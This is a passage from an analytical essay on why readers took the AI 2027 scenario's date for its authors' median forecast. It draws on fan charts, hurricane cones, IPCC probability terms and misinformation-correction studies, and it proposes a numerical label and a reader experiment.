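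The biggest changes in stated probabilities came from an event with no comparison group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave the talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or something comparably bad, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

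Those medians exaggerate the change, because people chose between wide bands. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their probability afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, if written scenarios work similarly, the readers they sway most easily will also be the least likely to know that the authors' medians were later than the scenario's dates.

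*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small pilot, the only one in which people read a crisis scenario involving AI and then gave probabilities. In it, 42 members of a LessWrong chat channel estimated how likely the US and China were to take four cooperative actions. About half first read about a hypothetical crisis and decided how to respond, and 38% of that group authorised a military strike. Those who read about the crisis gave higher probabilities of cooperation than those who didn't (p = 0.040 on a combined test).

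This result is weak and comes from a few people who already knew the subject, so it could easily disappear in a larger sample. If it held up, reading a scenario could also make events outside its plot seem more likely. For example, someone who reads the race ending of *AI 2027* might expect governments to prevent it, and so predict a later date for superintelligence than before.

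## Disclaimers, labels and displays that have been tried

Researchers did not tell readers in any of the experiments on AI texts that the author expected a later date than the one in the text. The *AI 2027* team told its readers this in several places over nine months, yet some still took 2027 as the expected year. Central banks and weather services have had a similar problem for much longer, because they also publish one central path when the outcome is uncertain.

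### What the AI 2027 team tried

The first disclaimer was a footnote on the front page of AI 2027, in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors described their median timelines to AGI as "somewhat longer" than the scenario's. The phrase covered both Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031. Readers who wanted numbers had to look in the timelines forecast, which was mainly about the superhuman coder rather than AGI.

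In the third footnote, the team defended the scenario against the charge of hype, calling it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. That claim is much safer than the one the title suggests, and it would have suited a story set in 2029 just as well.

Kokotajlo and colleagues put another warning inside the story, in a box just before January 2027. They explained that their forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, but that from 2027 AI speeds up AI research, which makes events much harder to predict. During 2027 the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

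The box is the only one of these early warnings that includes a number, but the number is for how long the change takes once it has begun, not when it begins. The authors also called this pace "roughly our median guess". A hurried reader could easily take that to mean that 2027 was their median date, the opposite of what they had written in the first footnote.

Kokotajlo did give a specific year, 2028, in a public post in February 2025, but that was two months before the scenario came out, so only people who already followed him were likely to know it. He also recalled explaining the difference between his mode and his median to Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times.

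The explanation did not reach everyone who saw Roose's column. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted it as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), with a photo caption that quotes Kokotajlo predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Anyone who read only the caption would have seen a flat prediction in his own words. Kokotajlo later wrote that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference.

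Kokotajlo had the same trouble on Interesting Times, a New York Times podcast. The host, Ross Douthat, opened by telling listeners that on Kokotajlo's forecast "some kind of machine god" might be with us by 2027. While summarising the story, Kokotajlo said that it was only one scenario, that things could go faster or slower, and that he was now guessing 2028. But listeners had already heard the earlier date, and a clip of the opening would not have included his disclaimer.

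Kokotajlo and colleagues again gave no median in the note they added to the front page on 22 November 2025. They linked the words "somewhat longer" to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms, which could show readers why a median might come after a mode. Another link leads to the group's latest forecasts, but neither page gives the earlier medians.

The fullest correction was the January 2026 post in which AI Futures Project put its forecasts in a table. For each milestone, separate columns give the mode (the most likely year), the median, and the result of a model run on median inputs. Separate rows give the authors' final judgements, the two models from April 2025, and the newer model. This layout is right because it keeps readers from accidentally comparing an old mode with a new median. But readers have to find the group's blog and scroll sideways to see the whole table.

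The group's forecasting website now defaults to Kokotajlo's settings, which should help visitors who assume that the first date they see is the best-known author's. They can still mistake a single run of the model for his final forecast.

None of these measures would have reached someone who saw only the title. Scott Alexander's subtitle about 2028 came closest, since it stood directly under the headline of his launch post. For social media links to the scenario itself, the team had supplied the title "AI 2027" and the description "A research-backed AI scenario forecast", neither of which mentioned a later median. Some readers explained the point to each other, and *thoughts on ai 2027* has a passage headed "Mode ≠ Median".

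### The Bank of England's "mode"

The Bank of England began labelling its central inflation forecast as a mode, meaning the most likely outcome, in the 1990s. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, publishes projections for the next few years, and the headline projection was the mode for most of the time since then. In February 1996 the Bank began to draw the projection inside a "fan chart", with coloured bands that spread out from the latest figure and grow paler towards the edges. In the later version of the chart, the committee expected inflation to fall within the darkest band 30 times out of 100, and anywhere in the coloured area 90 times out of 100.

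To draw the fan, the Bank used a "two-piece normal" distribution, which consists of two half bell curves of different widths joined at the mode. The widths determine how much probability lies on each side:

- chance of an outcome below the mode = lower width / (lower width + upper width)

If the upper side of an inflation forecast's distribution is one and a half times as wide as the lower side, inflation has a 40% chance of falling below the mode and a 60% chance of exceeding it. Someone who mistakes this mode for a median is therefore not badly wrong. In the illustrative AI forecast from earlier, only 21% of the probability lies before the mode, a split that would require the later side to be almost four times as wide as the earlier one. Labelling the central value a "mode" without describing the skew therefore omits far more in an AI forecast like this one than it usually does in an inflation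 forecast.

Even for inflation, the mode was sometimes misleading. In November 2023 the committee's most likely path had inflation returning to the 2% target by the end of 2025 and then falling below it. The committee thought inflation was more likely to overshoot this path than undershoot it, so it also published the mean, which was 2.2% two years ahead. Someone who read only the modal path could have concluded that the Bank had interest rates slightly too high, when the mean could have suggested they were slightly too low.

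By then the Bank had asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, after inflation had risen far above what it and most other forecasters expected. In his April 2024 report, Bernanke recommended that the Bank drop the fan charts. He wrote that they had weak conceptual foundations, that they gave little useful information the Bank couldn't convey more directly, and that the public paid them little attention. He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios showing how it might react if events took another course.

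The Bank agreed to act on the recommendations but did not drop the fan charts immediately. In November 2024 its report set out three cases for how persistent inflation might be and based the forecast on one of them. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside the central projection, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025, the committee's minutes have included a short statement from each member. These statements make it harder to mistake one projection for the view of all nine members. Some readers of *AI 2027* made that mistake about its five authors.

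Bernanke's verdict on the Bank of England's fan charts is an experienced judgement, not a measurement of what readers understood. It still counts against relying on a correct technical label, because the Bank's forecasts go largely to specialist economists and journalists, who had almost thirty years to get used to the chart.

### Lines, cones and sets of tracks

Researchers have tested hurricane maps on ordinary readers much more thoroughly. The US National Hurricane Center's standard map shows a storm's forecast track over the next few days as a line, inside a white cone that widens with time to show where the storm's centre may go. Forecasters size the cone so that it would have contained about two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years. The centre should therefore leave the cone fairly often, and the storm's wind and rain can reach well beyond it.

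In August 2004 the forecast line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, Florida. The storm turned early and struck further south, around Punta Gorda, which was inside the forecast cone. In 2007 Kenneth Broad and colleagues examined coverage of the 2004 season and argued that many people had paid too much attention to the line. The obvious remedy is to remove the line, and the Hurricane Center offers a version of the map without it.

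Experiments give little support to that remedy. In 2014 Hao-Che Wu and colleagues gave 162 students forecasts for imaginary hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico. Some saw only the track line, some only the cone, and others both. The students divided the coast into eight sectors and judged how likely the storm was to strike each one. They gave the highest probability to the sector the storm was heading for, but gave the other sectors some chance too. Their judgements hardly differed between the three displays.

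The students evidently knew that hurricanes can miss their forecast tracks, whatever the map showed. Most readers of an AI scenario have never watched a dated AI forecast turn out early or late, so they are more likely to depend on what the author tells them.

The line can also have a benefit. Robert Meyer and colleagues (2013) ran a computer simulation in which Florida residents followed an approaching storm, read the news and decided how to prepare. Those whose maps included a track line prepared more than those who saw only a cone, even when they lived far from the line. This is some of the better evidence that showing a definite path prompts people to act. It may not apply to AI scenarios, because a hurricane is only days away and Floridians generally know how to prepare for one. The researchers also measured intentions in a simulation rather than real preparations.

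Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr found in 2017 that people often took the widening cone in a storm forecast to mean that the storm itself was growing. When people saw many possible tracks instead, their judgements better matched the underlying probabilities, but they gave too much weight to whether a track passed through a particular point when judging the danger there. In 2020, Padilla and colleagues found that people expected more damage at a place that a track crossed than at a nearby place between two tracks. Showing more tracks and explaining what the tracks meant each weakened this effect, but neither removed it.

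Each of these displays has a rough counterpart in AI forecasting. The year in a title is like the track line. A range such as "2026 to 2034" is like the cone. People misread the cone as the size of the storm, and a reader could similarly misread the range as the time AGI will take to arrive once it starts. A set of scenarios is like a set of tracks. Someone who has read stories set in 2027, 2030 and 2035 may feel that 2030 is more dangerous than 2029, although the authors chose 2030 only because the story needed a date. These comparisons are guesses, since the hurricane studies concerned places on a map and not dates. The 2020 result is probably the most relevant to disclaimers, because the explanation was clear and well timed but still only partly worked.

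### Numbers beside the words

Most of the *AI 2027* disclaimers used words such as "somewhat longer" and "most likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, is stricter. It assigns each probability word a numerical range and prints the definitions in its reports. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, and "likely" means at least 66%.

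David Budescu and colleagues have tested how well readers understand the IPCC's probability terms, most extensively in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range next to the term in the sentence. People who had only the table tended to give estimates much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Those who saw the range in the sentence came closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between terms.

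Both groups had access to the definitions, so the benefit came from putting them where people were already reading. That is a good reason to doubt that the footnote in *AI 2027* worked well, since readers had to leave the main text even to see the word "mode" and then follow another link to find a number. The result also suggests that the foreword note could have replaced "Our most likely year was 2027" with "our most likely year was 2027, although we thought AGI would more likely than not come later", followed by each author's median.

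Budescu's team did not test the phrase "most likely year", which seems especially easy to misread. In the illustration, the most likely year has a probability of 19%, but in ordinary speech "likely" means a probability above 50%.

Numbers can also be ambiguous if readers don't know what they refer to. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days with a forecast like this. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time. Readers could similarly take a bare "19% for 2027" as the chance that AGI arrives during 2027, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 (38% in the illustration), or the chance that the whole story comes true (almost zero).

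Some authors may worry that a wide range will make them look ignorant. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but it lowered their trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range. These results count against the claim that the public can't cope with a range, although the ranges tested were narrow and described the present. An 80% range that spans eight years could lower trust more.

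### Whether a correction undoes a first impression

The foreword note and the January table came months after most people had first heard of *AI 2027*. People can keep using a claim after learning that it is false. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in 2020 and found that, on average, a correction removed most of a false claim's influence but not quite all of it (r = −0.05).

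That average is fairly encouraging, but several conditions that weakened corrections apply here. Corrections did less when the original claim came from a credible source, when people had met it repeatedly, and when time had passed before the correction. The source for *AI 2027* was a former OpenAI researcher, its title repeats the year whenever anyone mentions the scenario, and the correction came more than seven months later. But corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the original claim, which is in the team's favour.

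These studies were mostly about false statements, such as a wrong cause for a warehouse fire. The title *AI 2027* is not false, and the authors were correcting what people had inferred from it. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment that is closer to this case. They gave people newspaper articles with headlines that were accurate but misleading, because they stressed a minor part of the article. The headlines affected what people remembered and inferred, even though they had the full article. A year in a title could similarly affect what readers remember and infer from a scenario, even if its footnotes are accurate.

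The evidence is mixed on whether a caveat should come first. Ecker and colleagues found in 2010 that warning people in advance about misleading information reduced its influence without eliminating it. In 2021, Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed people true and false news headlines with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or after each one. A week later, tags shown afterwards had reduced mistakes by about 25%, compared with about 9% for tags shown at the same time and 6% for tags shown beforehand. The researchers suggested that people remember feedback better once they have formed their own view.

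A scenario's author could reasonably repeat the caveat at the end, because a reader who has just read about AGI arriving in 2027 may have started to believe it. People who never open the scenario will see a caveat only if it is beside the title.

### A worked label

The example label below uses the invented forecast from the start of this discussion, which is dated April 2025 and has a median wait of 3.5 years and a sigma of 0.8. It does not represent any real author's view.

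> In this story, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can) arrives in February 2027. We think there is a 19% chance it will arrive during 2027. Out of 100 ways the future could go, this AI arrives before the story's date in about 21 and after that date in about 79. Our median is late 2028, and we are 80% confident it will arrive between mid-2026 and the end of 2034.

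The third sentence gives the story's percentile, which is the 21st. The 80% range comes from multiplying and dividing the median wait by the same factor:

- factor = exp(1.28 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8
- early end = 3.5 / 2.8 ≈ 1.25 years, which falls in mid-2026
- late end = 3.5 × 2.8 ≈ 9.8 years, which falls at the end of 2034

Putting the 19% in the text itself has the strongest support, because Budescu's team tested almost exactly that choice on thousands of people. The study of rain forecasts indirectly supports naming the milestone and writing "during 2027". The research on trust also indirectly supports giving the 80% range, within the limits already mentioned.

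Percentiles can confuse readers because they can be counted from either end. Alexander's "80th percentile fast scenario" and "the 21st percentile of our forecast" put a story in nearly the same place, but the first is counted from the slow end and the second from the early end, so a reader who sees both could think they are opposites. Writing "21 futures before the date and 79 after" avoids this problem. Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack question gives some reason to think counts are clearer than percentages, although the participants weren't reading forecasts.

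No experiment described here tested whether giving the median beside a scenario's earlier date changes what readers believe. The practical reason to include it is that a journalist who has the median from the start can compare it with next year's median and does not have to use the year in the scenario's title. A real label should also state what the forecast assumes, as Lifland and colleagues have done since August 2026, because a reader who doesn't realize that a forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown will expect AGI too soon.

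The 75-word label is too long for a headline or a link preview. A subtitle such as "A story set earlier than we expect" has seven words and no numbers, but it corrects the most common mistake and can appear alongside the title. The team could also use it as the description under shared links, which now reads "A research-backed AI scenario forecast".

An author could test these options before publishing by randomly assigning readers to the same scenario with a footnote, the full label, the short subtitle, or no year in the title, and then asking them what chance the author gave AGI of arriving by the end of 2027. The right answer in the illustration is 38%. If 60% of readers with the footnote guessed far too high and the label cut this to 50%, the test would need just under 400 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI experiments by Field and Wilson had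 about 25 readers per text.
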